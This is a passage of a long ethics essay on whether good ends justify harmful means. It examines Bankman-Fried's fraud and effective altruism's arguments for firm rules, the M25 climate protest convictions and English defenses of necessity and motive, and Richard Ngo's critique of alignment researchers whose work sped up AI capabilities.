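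His own later statements don't settle the matter. A few days after the collapse, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper asked him privately whether his talk about ethics had been mostly a front. He replied that a lot of it was, but not all. When Piper published the messages, he said he had thought he was writing to a friend, and later that he had meant the things companies do to look good. At his sentencing he called his decisions bad, but neither selfish nor selfless. By 2026 he had an obvious interest in how people saw him. *Sam Bankman-Fried Loses Bid For New Trial In FTX Case* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Kaplan, who denied Bankman-Fried's motion for a new trial in April, thought it was partly an attempt to repair his reputation. The messages to Piper deserve a little more weight because he didn't expect anyone else to read them, but he had just lost everything and may have been sneering at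 things he used to believe.

On this evidence, his beliefs probably removed one obstacle to the fraud, but nobody can tell whether he would have committed it without them. The case is also weak evidence for prospective licensing. Ellison described a man who thought a rule against stealing did not bind him if breaking it did more good, and a person can hold that justification without thinking he has earned the right to steal.

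Bankman-Fried's moral credentials may have affected the people around him more than they affected him. Alter (2023) reported in Time that several people who had left Alameda in 2018 warned leaders of effective altruism, including MacAskill, about his honesty and handling of risk. Their warnings were about how he ran Alameda, not about theft from FTX's customers. Still, a billionaire who slept on a beanbag and promised to give everything away seemed unlikely to steal, and those who expected to receive his money had little incentive to investigate.

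### What effective altruists had said beforehand

Several prominent people in the movement had warned against this kind of reasoning. In *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job in order to do more good?*, an article for 80,000 Hours, Todd and MacAskill (2017) concluded that doing harmful work to fund donations is a mistake "in the vast majority of cases", even if the benefits seem greater than the harm. They argued that people easily underestimate the harm they do and may damage their own character and the reputation of their cause. They also argued that nobody can be certain which moral theory is true, so a consequentialist should give some weight to the view that harming people is wrong whatever good comes of it.

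Their conclusion allows exceptions. If we give that view only some weight, a very large benefit could still justify a small harm, and the person who wants to do the harm will estimate both. FTX would not have qualified as an exception on any honest estimate. The replaceability argument could not have justified Bankman-Fried's actions either, because no other exchange would have stolen the same deposits if he had not.

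Ord came closest to describing the danger in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk. He wrote that when something immensely important is at stake, "people feel licensed to do whatever it takes to succeed". He told readers never to give in to this temptation, partly because one person acting without integrity could discredit the whole cause.

In September 2022, two months before FTX failed, Holden Karnofsky, who had helped found two of the movement's main grantmaking and charity-research organizations, published a more general warning, *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. He argued that people who maximize one thing will sacrifice everything else for it, which is a terrible idea unless they are sure they have chosen the right thing. Effective altruists try to maximize the good, but they disagree about what that is and can't measure it. Karnofsky thought the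 movement had mostly avoided disaster because its members did not fully follow its central idea. They kept promises and told the truth as other people do, without first calculating whether they should. This is reassuring about most members but not about the theory, since it implies that they behave well because they don't fully follow it.

### How someone who counts results can defend firm rules

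According to Ellison, Bankman-Fried thought consequentialists could not justify rules against lying and stealing. Consequentialists have at least two good arguments for such rules.

One risk a consequentialist has to count is the loss of trust. If an exchange announced that it would keep deposits safe unless it calculated that it could do more good by spending them, nobody would deposit anything. The exchange can profit from making exceptions only if its customers believe that it makes none. Each exception therefore depends on a lie and puts at risk the trust that makes exchanges, banks and charities possible.

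The other argument is about the person doing the calculating. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people evolved to seek power while sincerely believing that they seek it for everyone's good. A person's conclusion that breaking the rules would benefit the group is therefore poor evidence that it would. Philosophers ask whether it would be right to kill one innocent person if that were certain to save five. Yudkowsky answered that he could never be in that position, because he could not trust his own certainty.

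Suppose, using invented numbers, that a powerful person faces 1,000 decisions about whether to break a serious rule. Breaking it would do more good than harm in ten cases, and he recognizes nine of them. It would do more harm than good in the other 990, but out of ambition or fear he misjudges a tenth of those, or 99. He will therefore decide to break the rule 108 times and be right nine times, or about 8 percent of the time. Thinking harder about each case won't help if the same ambition and fear affect his second thoughts too. He would do better to decide in advance never to break the rule, even though he knows this will be the wrong choice in ten cases.

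The philosopher R. M. Hare built this into a general theory in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He argued that people should use careful consequentialist reasoning when they have time and nothing to gain, mainly to choose which rules and habits to live by. In daily life they should follow those rules without recalculating, because someone who looks for an exception every time has not really adopted the rule.

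J. J. C. Smart, an Australian utilitarian, had already called this "rule worship" in 1956, objecting that if the only point of a rule is to produce good results, it seems irrational to keep it when we know that breaking it would be better. Yudkowsky's reply is that we hardly ever know this. But he applied his argument only to humans, and accepted that a mind less prone to being corrupted by power, such as a well-designed artificial one, would be right to kill one person to save five. Since the rule is a precaution against bad judgment, anyone who is sure that his judgment is good will see no reason to follow it.

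The argument for keeping the rule can also fail when the stakes are high. In the example, the person would be wrong eleven times for each time he was right, so the rule is worth keeping if good and bad exceptions are about the same size. But if each good exception did twenty times as much good as each bad one did harm, he should break the rule whenever he thought an exception was justified. Brad Hooker, who defends a form of consequentialism based on rules in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), includes a rule to prevent disasters, even if that means breaking other rules. Somebody who believes that the survival of humanity depends on his bank balance will see any threat to his money as a disaster that this rule tells him to prevent.

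A consequentialist can answer that the error rate would rise with the stakes. The larger the good a person thinks he is serving, the more power and admiration he stands to gain by believing it, and the less anyone around him will dare to argue. If his mistakes multiply as quickly as the stakes he imagines, he should not trust himself however high those stakes are. This seems plausible but is hard to measure, and the laboratory experiments on licensing don't test it. Customers who want more protection than this argument gives need a side constraint against taking their money, however good the case for taking it is.

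### Whether the theory is to blame

Soon after FTX collapsed, Crary, the philosopher Lori Gruen and the writer Carol J. Adams published *The Predictably Grievous Harms of Effective Altruism*. They had just edited a volume of critical essays on the movement, many by animal advocates. They argued that the fraud drew attention to a fault the movement already had. In their view, the movement does harm even when its members are honest, because it treats doing good as a matter of measuring results and steers money away from work that it can't easily measure. They rejected the view that Bankman-Fried was one dishonest man who had betrayed a sound philosophy.

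After the collapse, MacAskill pointed out that he, Ord and Karnofsky had all written against the idea that the ends justify the means, and said that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose it. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism*, blamed a crude version of utilitarianism. A naive utilitarian does whatever his latest calculation recommends, while a prudent one knows how often such calculations go wrong and keeps to reliable rules. Chappell argues that people should be prudent by utilitarianism's own standard, because prudence has better results.

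The defenders are right that the fraud was wrong under the theory, properly applied, because it destroyed billions of dollars and much of the goodwill that the movement depended on. Tens of thousands of people have also taken up effective altruism, many of them in finance, and only one group of them is known to have committed fraud on anything like this scale. If the philosophy reliably produced thieves, we would expect to see more of them.

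But the warnings were no use against someone who had heard the argument for firm rules and rejected it, as Bankman-Fried seems to have done. A consequentialist who steals may only have misjudged the consequences, while a Kantian who steals has to ignore his theory or misread it badly. The critics are therefore right about a real weakness, though it is narrower than the one they describe. It doesn't show that measuring results is a bad way to choose between two charities, and it isn't unique to effective altruism, since Kopelev took grain from starving people without ever having heard of expected value.

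### Whether repayment cancels the wrong

Bankman-Fried has argued that FTX always had enough assets to repay everyone but could not sell them fast enough. Later events partly support his argument. FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic, an AI company, and the bankruptcy managers sold that stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. That October, a bankruptcy court approved a plan under which most customers were to receive about 118 percent of their claims.

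The FTX bankruptcy plan valued customers' claims at the prices of November 2022, near the bottom of the market. A customer who had owned one bitcoin had a claim of about $16,900 and could expect to receive about $20,000. By the time the court approved the plan, a bitcoin cost more than $60,000. He would therefore get back more dollars than he had lost, but only enough to buy about a third of a bitcoin, after two years without access to his savings.

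The appeals court held that the verdict would stand even if the customer had received the whole coin with interest. The jury had heard that if Bankman-Fried meant to deprive customers of their money by deceit, even temporarily, "no amount of honest belief" that they would eventually benefit could excuse him. The Supreme Court had since ruled in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that a person can commit fraud without intending anyone to lose money. In its opinion, which FindLaw reprints, the appeals court reasoned that the fraud was complete as soon as the money went to Alameda, and that the investments' later value was irrelevant.

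The law seems right about the ethics here. Kaplan compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas, wins, and pays his victims back. The thief had no more right to make the bet than if he had lost. Likewise, even if the brakes on Marta's bus hold all the way to the vote and the volunteers are unharmed, she has still hidden from them a danger they were entitled to know about.

Consequentialists can judge an act by its actual results or by the results a person could reasonably expect at the time. If actual results decide, a lucky investment could have made the fraud right after the fact, and nobody could have known whether it was right while there was still time to stop it. Most consequentialists therefore judge by expected results. By that standard, the repayment doesn't excuse Bankman-Fried, because investing in a young AI company was not a reasonable way to keep a promise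 that deposits were safe.

Repayment does reduce what Bankman-Fried still owes his customers. It also gives him a better defense than most people with distant goals could offer, because the money eventually went back to the people he took it from. If he had spent their deposits on malaria nets and saved a million children, the customers would have had nothing.

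## The M25 motorway protests and how courts treat a good cause

In November 2022, the month FTX collapsed, supporters of the British climate group Just Stop Oil climbed onto sign gantries above the M25, London's orbital motorway. They wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects. Unlike Bankman-Fried, whose fraud depended on secrecy, they acted in public and expected to go to prison.

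### The plan and the sentences

The Court of Appeal's *Julian Roger Hallam & Ors v R* (2025) describes how Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the group, explained the plan to potential climbers on a Zoom call on November 2. He said that blocking a circular motorway at evenly spaced points would fill it with cars and back traffic up onto every road that fed it. Daniel Shaw chaired the call, and Louise Lancaster, Lucia Whittaker de Abreu and Cressida Gethin described their own past protests to encourage the volunteers. The Independent reported that a journalist from the Sun had joined the call by pretending to be interested and passed recordings to the police.

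Between November 7 and 10, police arrested 45 people who had climbed gantries or tried to. According to the trial judge, Christopher Hehir, the protest delayed 708,523 vehicles by a total of 50,856 hours and cost the economy £769,966. London's Metropolitan Police alone spent more than £1 million. The delay averaged about four minutes per vehicle, but some people missed funerals. Hallam had hoped for total gridlock, which never happened. Hehir thought gridlock would have been catastrophic for food supplies and public order, and the law required him to consider the harm the five had intended as well as the harm they caused.

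In July 2024 a jury convicted all five of conspiracy to cause a public nuisance. Hehir told them they had gone from concerned campaigners to fanatics and had appointed themselves "sole arbiters of what should be done about climate change", according to The London Economic. The Court of Appeal found his sentences too long and reduced them in March 2025:

| Defendant | Sentence in 2024 | Sentence after appeal |
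|---|---|---|
| Hallam | 5 years | 4 years |
| Shaw | 4 years | 3 years |
| Lancaster | 4 years | 3 years |
| Whittaker de Abreu | 4 years | 2½ years |
| Gethin | 4 years | 2½ years |

Whittaker de Abreu got a larger reduction partly because she had not offended again, and Gethin because she had been only 20. The five then tried to appeal further, but the UK Supreme Court refused permission in October, finding no arguable point of law (*R v Hallam and others*, 2025).

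### Necessity

The Court of Appeal's *Thacker and ors* (2021) gives the traditional test for the defense of necessity. The act must be needed to avoid an "inevitable and irreparable evil", it must go no further than is reasonably necessary, and the harm it does must not be out of proportion to the evil it avoids. A related defense, duress of circumstances, covers someone who was driven to act by a reasonable fear of death or serious injury, if a sober person of reasonable firmness might have done the same. In Austin's terms, necessity looks like a justification and duress more like an excuse.

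The Stansted defendants had a much better claim to necessity than the M25 protesters. In March 2017, fifteen activists broke through the fence at Stansted Airport to stop a plane from taking some 60 deportees to West Africa. They said they feared that people on board would be killed or seriously hurt. The danger was immediate, the people at risk were on one plane, and stopping it would keep them in Britain at least for the night.

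The Court of Appeal held that the trial judge was still right not to let the jury consider necessity. It relied on Lord Hoffmann's opinion in *R v Jones* (2006), which concerned people who damaged military bases in protest against the Iraq war. Hoffmann said that courts must judge such acts "in the context of a functioning state", where people can take legal disputes to court and political disputes to the voters. In such a state, even a reasonable belief that the government is acting unlawfully does not justify a crime. The court nevertheless quashed the fifteen convictions because prosecutors had charged the defendants under a law meant for far more dangerous conduct.

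Cammiss, Hayes and Doherty argue in *Necessity, Non-Violent Direct Activism, and the Stansted 15* that this effectively bars the defense in every case of direct action. They point out that an earlier court let a defendant with several motives plead duress, so long as one was to avoid death or serious injury. The same reasoning could apply to an activist who opposes all deportations but is also trying to save a particular passenger.

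Their argument is persuasive for Stansted but would not have helped Hallam much. Stopping a plane directly prevents its passengers from being flown out, but blocking a motorway could prevent climate deaths only if ministers gave in, companies then produced less oil, and other countries did not make up the difference. Even without Hoffmann's rule, Hallam would have had trouble showing that the protest was needed to avoid the evil he feared.

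Hehir called Hoffmann's opinion his "lodestar", according to Real Media's *Law what is it good for*. Just Stop Oil reported that he also told the jury man-made climate change was "entirely irrelevant" to the charges, although both sides had agreed on a set of facts about it. At the trial of six other gantry climbers in October 2025, Judge Perrins ruled out the defenses of necessity and "reasonable excuse". "This is a court of law, not a court of morals," he explained, as quoted by Just Stop Oil (2025). Perrins said that a genuine belief in being morally justified was no defense to public nuisance. Four of the six went to prison for up to 30 months.

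### The owner's consent

People who damage property in England have a lawful excuse if they believed the owner would have consented. The Court of Appeal's *Attorney General's Reference on a Point of Law No 1 of 2023* (2024) gives the example of a stranger who breaks a car window to free a child on a hot day. The belief must be honest but need not be reasonable. In a 1981 case, the High Court quashed the conviction of a drunk woman who broke a window to get into the wrong house, mistaking it for the home of a friend who had let her treat that home as her own.

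This made the defense attractive to climate activists, who were usually sincere. In 2020 members of the group Beyond Politics threw pink paint at the offices of Greenpeace, Amnesty International, Christian Aid and Friends of the Earth, and then at the headquarters of four political parties. Repairs at Christian Aid alone cost £9,458. A jury acquitted one defendant, who had told them that the people in charge would have consented to "a bit of pink paint" if they had been emotionally engaged with the climate emergency.

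The Attorney General asked the Court of Appeal to clarify the law, which could not affect the acquittal. The court answered that a defendant must have been sure, at the time, that the owner would have consented. Being sure that the owner might or should have consented is not enough. The defendant may assume that the owner knew the damage was part of a climate change protest, but the importance and urgency of the cause don't count, and neither does any chance that the damage would change the owner's mind. The acquitted woman had said that the paint needed to have "a shock impact, so they wake up", which suggests that she expected the owners to agree only afterwards.

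Only the person who bears the harm can consent to it, but the activists consented on the owners' behalf. People who are certain of their cause easily believe that anyone who understood it would agree, just as Kopelev was sure he knew what was good for the peasants. The court made that belief harder to rely on by basing its test on what the owners would have said before anyone had persuaded them.

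The statutory defense covers damage to property, so it was little help to people charged with blocking a road. The climbers who stood trial in 2025 tried to argue implied consent, but Perrins rejected that as well.

### A conscientious motive

The protesters' goal did count a little at sentencing. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *R v Trowland* (2023), about two men who climbed the bridge that carries the M25 over the Thames and closed it for about 40 hours. The court said that a conscientious motive can make an offender less culpable, but less so the more extreme or disproportionate his actions are. The trial judge had reduced the men's sentences by 25 percent for their motives, a reduction the Court of Appeal thought arguably generous. It upheld sentences of three years for one man and two years and seven months for the other.

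Judges are not allowed to assess the merits of the cause, so a man who blocked the M25 because he sincerely wanted more oil drilling could ask for the same reduction as Hallam. The court reduces the sentence because of what the motive shows about the offender, whether or not the distant good is real or valuable. The reduction is therefore closer to a partial excuse than to a justification.

In the M25 case, Hehir wrongly gave the five no credit for their motives. The Court of Appeal corrected this but did not say how much of each reduction was due to motive, and ruled that judges need not say. It also reduced Hallam's sentence because he had never been sent straight to prison before and because it wanted to avoid a general rise in sentences. Ní Chearnaigh (2026), in *Climate protest and conscientious motivation after R v Hallam*, points out that the lack of a breakdown makes the weight a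 judge gives to motive hard to challenge. An appellant may be able to show only that the judge ignored motive altogether or that the whole sentence was far too long.

The courts gave almost no weight to what psychologists would call moral credentials. In *Trowland*, the Court of Appeal said that references to the protesters' good character deserved no significant weight, because people who commit this kind of offense are usually of good character. Hallam's years of activism counted against him, since they included eleven relevant convictions.

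A political motive can even make a prison sentence longer. In June 2026 a judge sentenced four members of the group Palestine Action for damaging an arms factory. They were not charged with terrorism, but the judge found that the damage had a "terrorist connection", partly because it was meant to advance a political cause. The longest sentence was more than seven years. Ní Chearnaigh thinks most climate protests fall outside this rule for now, because blocking a road isn't violent and doesn't seriously damage property.

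English law thus treated the harm Hallam intended differently from the good he intended. Hehir counted the planned gridlock as part of the offense even though it never happened, but he could not count the possible prevention of new oil fields as a benefit. This difference is probably right, though it seems lopsided, because Hallam had a mathematical model of how the motorway would fill with cars but nothing comparable to link the traffic jam to a government decision on oil.

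### Civil disobedience

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls gave the standard account of when people may break the law for a cause. He defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change a law or policy. People who commit it appeal to the majority's sense of justice, and they show respect for the legal system by acting openly and accepting the consequences. Rawls thought it could be justified in a nearly just society against serious and clear injustice, once ordinary political appeals had failed.

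Hoffmann described a similar understanding in *Jones*. He said civil disobedience has "a long and honourable history" in Britain, citing the suffragettes as an example. Protesters keep a sense of proportion and prove their sincerity by accepting the penalty. In return, the police and prosecutors show restraint, and the courts take the protesters' motives into account. Cammiss and colleagues call this "Hoffmann's Bargain".

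The M25 protesters met some of these conditions. The climbers acted in full view and waited for the police to bring them down. They may not have given the fair notice that Rawls wanted, but that condition is hard to meet, since police who know which gantries to guard can prevent the protest. The five organizers appealed against their long sentences, but people can do that and still accept that they will be punished. Hehir had a stronger objection, which was that four of them had turned the trial into another protest.

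The protesters clearly failed the condition of restraint. On the Zoom call, Hallam said he wanted enough disruption to "force this Government to respond". Rawls held that civil disobedience may warn but must not threaten, because someone who threatens people is no longer trying to convince them. The Court of Appeal made the same distinction between persuasion and compulsion, and called the protest peaceful only in the sense that it was nonviolent.

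Even so, the five M25 defendants acted differently from people who use moral licensing. People who practice civil disobedience ask others to judge them, while a person with a moral license thinks their past good deeds already excuse them. Marta made sure her volunteers could not object to the worn brakes, and Bankman-Fried sent a lender a false balance sheet. The five brought about 250 pages of evidence to court because they wanted a jury to decide whether they had been right. They reasoned about means and ends and did not rely on past good deeds.

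Hehir's phrase "sole arbiters" is still partly fair. The five were willing to have a court judge them afterwards, but the drivers had no say beforehand. People who accept punishment can also slip into moral licensing. A protester does this if she thinks her prison sentence makes up for the funeral somebody missed, because the sentence does nothing for the person she harmed.

### When lawful means have failed

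The protesters' best reply is that lawful methods had failed and that waiting also kills people. Climate campaigners had petitioned, marched and published scientific reports for decades, but in October 2022 the government opened another round of oil and gas licensing and planned to issue more than 100 licenses. Hoffmann assumed that people could take their case to the voters, but most of the people harmed by British emissions cannot vote in Britain because they live abroad or have not been born.

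The Justice Gap's *Righteous anger at climate policy doesn't give you a free pass* accuses the five of fixating on the long-term future of the planet. But part of the harm is already here. Both sides agreed at the trial that the world was on average 1.63 degrees Celsius warmer in the year to June 2024 than before industrialization.

John and colleagues cite an estimate that about 4,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide cause one death. The delays on the M25 add up to 5.8 years if each vehicle carried one person. If the protest had permanently kept that much carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere, it would have saved a life in exchange for those delays, the cost of policing and some risk of accidents. Someone who judges acts by their results could easily approve of that. The protest also imposed a far smaller sacrifice than Irena imposed on her city, and many people who would never excuse her germ test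 accept that a rail strike may make them late for work.

One weakness of this reply is that anyone who loses a political argument can say that lawful means have failed. In September 2000, British farmers and truck drivers who thought fuel taxes were ruining them blockaded oil refineries, and within days many filling stations had run dry. A rule that lets Hallam block the M25 because he is sure he is right would also permit their blockade. Rawls saw this problem and wanted groups with equally good cases to limit how often they broke the law. The other weakness is that people in 2080, who cannot vote against oil licenses, did not appoint Hallam to represent them.

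The reply is also weak because it assumes the protest worked. If the protest had no effect on emissions, it delayed drivers without saving anyone.

### Whether disruptive protest helps its cause

Just Stop Oil says in *Heathrow Five lose appeal against convictions for planning Heathrow action* (2026) that in 2024 it "successfully won its original demand" for no new oil and gas. The Labour government elected that July had promised to issue no new licenses. But the policy also followed years of lobbying by other organizations, and Labour might have adopted it anyway. The protesters' counterfactual credit depends on whether the policy would have come without them and, if so, how much later.

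Experiments suggest that disruption makes a movement less popular. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which 3,399 people learned about either moderate protests or extreme ones, such as blocking a highway. Extreme protests reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its cause in five. However, the experiments measured first reactions to a single protest, so they provide little evidence about what happens when an issue stays in the news for months.

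Radical protesters may also make other campaigners look more reasonable. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments, one about the climate movement, with 2,772 people. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison.

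Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues looked for this effect in the M25 protest. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024) reports their survey of 1,415 British adults before and after the week of disruption. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support Friends of the Earth more than before.

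This is the most relevant evidence, but it is weak. The rise was less than three percentage points, and there was no comparison group that had not heard about the protest. The United Nations climate conference had also opened in Egypt the day before the first climbers went up, so people were hearing more about the climate anyway. And people who think better of Friends of the Earth may not vote differently, let alone change the government's licensing policy.

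Studies of elections come closer to measuring political results. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) found that peaceful Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s tended to help the Democrats, by then the party more sympathetic to civil rights. To estimate the effect of the violent protests of April 1968, he used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics. He concluded that the violence moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters toward the Republicans. The M25 protest was neither violent nor purely an attempt to persuade, so it is unclear which result applies.

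Hallam could object that polls and votes are irrelevant because he wanted to make the disruption too expensive for the government to ignore. The protest failed by that standard, since four days on the gantries cost less than £0.8 million in an economy that produced about £7 billion a day in 2022. If the protest helped to end new licensing, it must have done so through publicity, and the group would need to show that it could not have got that publicity with less harm to the people on the road.

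## AI safety researchers inside the companies building advanced AI

Unlike Just Stop Oil, which tried to stop an industry from the outside, many people who fear that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity have gone to work for the companies that build it. They do AI safety research, particularly on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The same companies do capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, and the two kinds of work are often hard to tell apart.

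Many of these researchers have argued that AI may threaten humanity's survival but somebody will build it whatever any one person does, so it is better for careful people to take part, even if their work speeds it up. Sam Altman used a version of this argument in the email to Elon Musk that led to the founding of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) in September said that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors.

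This is an argument about means and ends, so it doesn't depend on past service. It also differs from Irena's reasoning about her germ test, because the good and the harm fall on the same people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Lena joins a company's safety team. Her research lowers the chance that AI destroys humanity by two in a million. Some of it also makes the company's models more useful, which brings dangerous AI closer and raises that chance by one in a million. If these figures are right, everyone is slightly safer, and Lena has sacrificed nobody for anybody else. If the figures are reversed, she has endangered everyone while believing she was protecting them. Nobody can measure either figure, and Lena's salary gives her a reason to believe the first is larger.

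### Ngo's history of alignment research

Richard Ngo, who worked on DeepMind's safety team and later at OpenAI, published a series of essays in 2026 about what he thinks went wrong in his field. Alignment researchers had meant to advance alignment faster than capabilities, so that people would know how to control powerful AI by the time it arrived. *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (Ngo, 2026) argues that they instead became one of the main forces speeding up capabilities.

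Ngo's most important example is training from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second model learns from their choices to predict which answers people will like. Developers then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. Paul Christiano, an influential alignment researcher then at OpenAI, saw this as a first step toward methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Ngo thinks the later steps mostly never came. The first step did make language models much better products. OpenAI reported that its human raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times larger.

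WebGPT let a language model browse the internet. Ngo recalls John Schulman, a founding member of OpenAI, presenting it as an alignment project because he expected a model that could look things up to be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment worked on it. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's success brought many billions of dollars into AI. Ngo does not remember how its makers justified the launch, but he guesses that they expected someone else to launch a similar product if they didn't.

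But the most likely "someone else" was another group of alignment researchers. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on human feedback at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind and helped persuade it to build large language models. Other OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic, whose first paper described building a general AI assistant in order to have something to align. Each group could say that holding back would achieve nothing because the others, who had the same fears, would go ahead. They could all be right about this and still be responsible for what they did together, like Parfit's two gunmen.

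In an earlier essay, Ngo calls this mistake "jumping down the slippery slope". People who think an outcome is inevitable stop worrying about contributing to it, and end up contributing a great deal. One of his examples is the $30 million that Open Philanthropy, a foundation linked to effective altruism, granted OpenAI in 2017 in return for a board seat. Donors had pledged OpenAI $1 billion, so the grant looked like a 3 percent contribution. According to a news report Ngo cites, donors eventually gave only about $133 million, which would make the foundation's share more than a fifth.

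Some of this history is disputable. Ngo criticized Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, for being unwilling to hold back an OpenAI paper showing how reliably language models improve with size. Ngo withdrew the claim after readers pointed to evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper by about six months, and one reported hearing that Amodei had opposed publishing it. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without human feedback if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations. The raters' preference for the smaller model may also be misleading, because that model had been trained on those particular raters' preferences. Ngo conceded that accounting for this could greatly reduce the hundredfold figure.

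### Whether progress now avoids a sharper jump later

Some researchers argued that faster progress was itself good for safety. They worried about an "overhang", a stock of unused resources that could suddenly make AI much more powerful. If the world has plenty of computer chips but nobody has tried hard to use them for AI, one discovery could take AI from harmless to dangerous within months. Christiano compared such neglected opportunities to dry tinder. On this view, it is safer to use them up early, while the resulting jump in AI's power would still be small.

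Some invented dates make the argument easier to judge. If companies push ahead now, AI becomes nearly dangerous in 2030 and takes four more years to surpass humans because chips are scarce. If they wait, it becomes nearly dangerous in 2033 but takes only one more year because chips are plentiful. Either way, AI surpasses humans in 2034. Pushing ahead gives researchers four years instead of one to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and has no downside.

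This result depends on the supply of chips growing at the same rate in both cases. If early success persuades investors to pay for many more chip factories, the last stage might take only a year and a half, and AI would surpass humans in mid-2031. Researchers would gain six months with the most relevant systems but lose two and a half years overall. Early success does seem to have attracted more investment. Ngo cites an estimate that investment in AI accounted for 39 percent of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

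Ngo also recalls Altman arguing in person, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress would reduce the overhang of chips. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build chip factories, which would have enlarged the overhang. Ngo complains that people defended speeding up whichever part of AI they worked on by assuming that some other part would hold progress back. As safety researchers found reasons to speed up each part, fewer parts were left to slow progress.

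Defenders of the argument replied on the same forum that Ngo had misstated it. They did not deny that pushing ahead would bring powerful AI sooner, but claimed that progress would be slower at each level of ability, which is when governments and researchers most need time. The claim is coherent and could still prove true of the final stage. But even Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who disagrees with Ngo about much else, thinks the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect.

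### The charge of motivated reasoning

Lena can only say what difference her work makes by imagining what would have happened if she had done something else. She can imagine many alternatives, and Ngo argues that money, prestige and the wish to matter lead people to choose the ones that suit them. He thinks this happened on a large scale inside AI companies. A reader described the result as "a kind of accounting fraud" in which people count the good they do as their own and assume the harm would have happened anyway. Owen counted the houses in his flooded city in the same way.

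Ngo includes himself in the charge. He recalls that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. While writing the essay, he discovered that he had once downvoted a forum post that challenged the field's reluctance to criticize AI companies. He thinks he did so because he feared alienating OpenAI. These admissions go against his own interest, so they deserve some weight, but they are better evidence about him than about his former colleagues.

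Ngo does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he doubts that anyone can do that calculation reliably. He is confident only that people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they intend, a pattern he calls pessimization, should not have great power. This makes his case more modest but also harder to prove. Many of the people he criticizes thought that speeding up AI was bad in itself but that other benefits outweighed the harm. As one reader pointed out, showing that they failed by their own standards would require weighing the harm against those benefits, which is the calculation Ngo says he can't do.

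Ngo answers that he can judge the quality of the reasoning without knowing how things turned out. He notes that when Christiano defended his own work on human feedback, he did not at first mention ChatGPT. That is surprising from someone Ngo otherwise considers unusually careful, but a single omission is weak evidence of a motive. Christiano and another OpenAI researcher, Jacob Hilton, also left the company to work at a small theoretical research group, which we would not expect of people drawn mainly by prestige. Ngo replied that such rewards matter less to people after a few years, but if staying at a company and leaving it both fit his theory, neither is much of a test of it.

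Another reader noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose early warnings shaped the field, had praised one of OpenAI's papers on human feedback. A third clarified that Yudkowsky had admired the paper's measurements of how the method fails when developers push it too far. Ngo called this surprising and useful, and said it moved him somewhat toward thinking the research had been a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

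### Replies from inside and outside the companies

Marks leads a team at Anthropic that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. Marks wrote that in Christiano's position he would have made the same choices, and that he ought to change course if those choices had made things worse. But he doubts that they did. Today's models do far less damage than they could. They write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language that people can read, and they are useful for some safety research. Marks thinks earlier alignment work deserves part of the credit for this, though Ngo thinks most of it was luck.

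Marks also argued that alignment research will almost inevitably help companies sell AI, since many of the faults customers notice are alignment faults. For example, a model that ignores instructions is both unsafe and hard to sell. If he is right, Ngo has not refuted the researchers' argument by showing that their work sped up AI, because they accepted from the beginning that it would. Their argument depends on what the work achieved in return.

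Marks compared his own position to that of engineers who improve the targeting of weapons, hoping to spare civilians but knowing that they also make their army more effective. Ngo liked the comparison and extended it. He imagined a movement founded before 1914 to prevent a great war, whose leaders take jobs designing more accurate weapons. The weapons work so well that investors put large sums into arms, and the movement's younger members come to see weapons design as the normal way to work for peace. Each engineer may truthfully say that each of his shells kills fewer bystanders than an old one did, even if there are now far more shells.

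Marks does not defend the broadest form of the argument. He thinks that speeding up one's favorite AI company is very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world, and that several independent and government research groups are substantially better places to work. He also tests his own research by asking whether he would be glad for every AI company to learn of it. Work that passes this test can't be merely a way of helping Anthropic win. He admits that he has been publishing less lately and says this may be a bad sign.

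Others doubted that the field had a better option. One of them suggested that making AI more capable was easier than making it safe, and that any convincing warning about AI's power was bound to attract people who wanted to build it. Ngo wishes that more researchers had worked on the basic theory of intelligent agents, as he does now. His critics answer that this theory has produced little they can use. The choice is harder to call a mistake if no alternative would have worked, though researchers could still have contributed less to the race.

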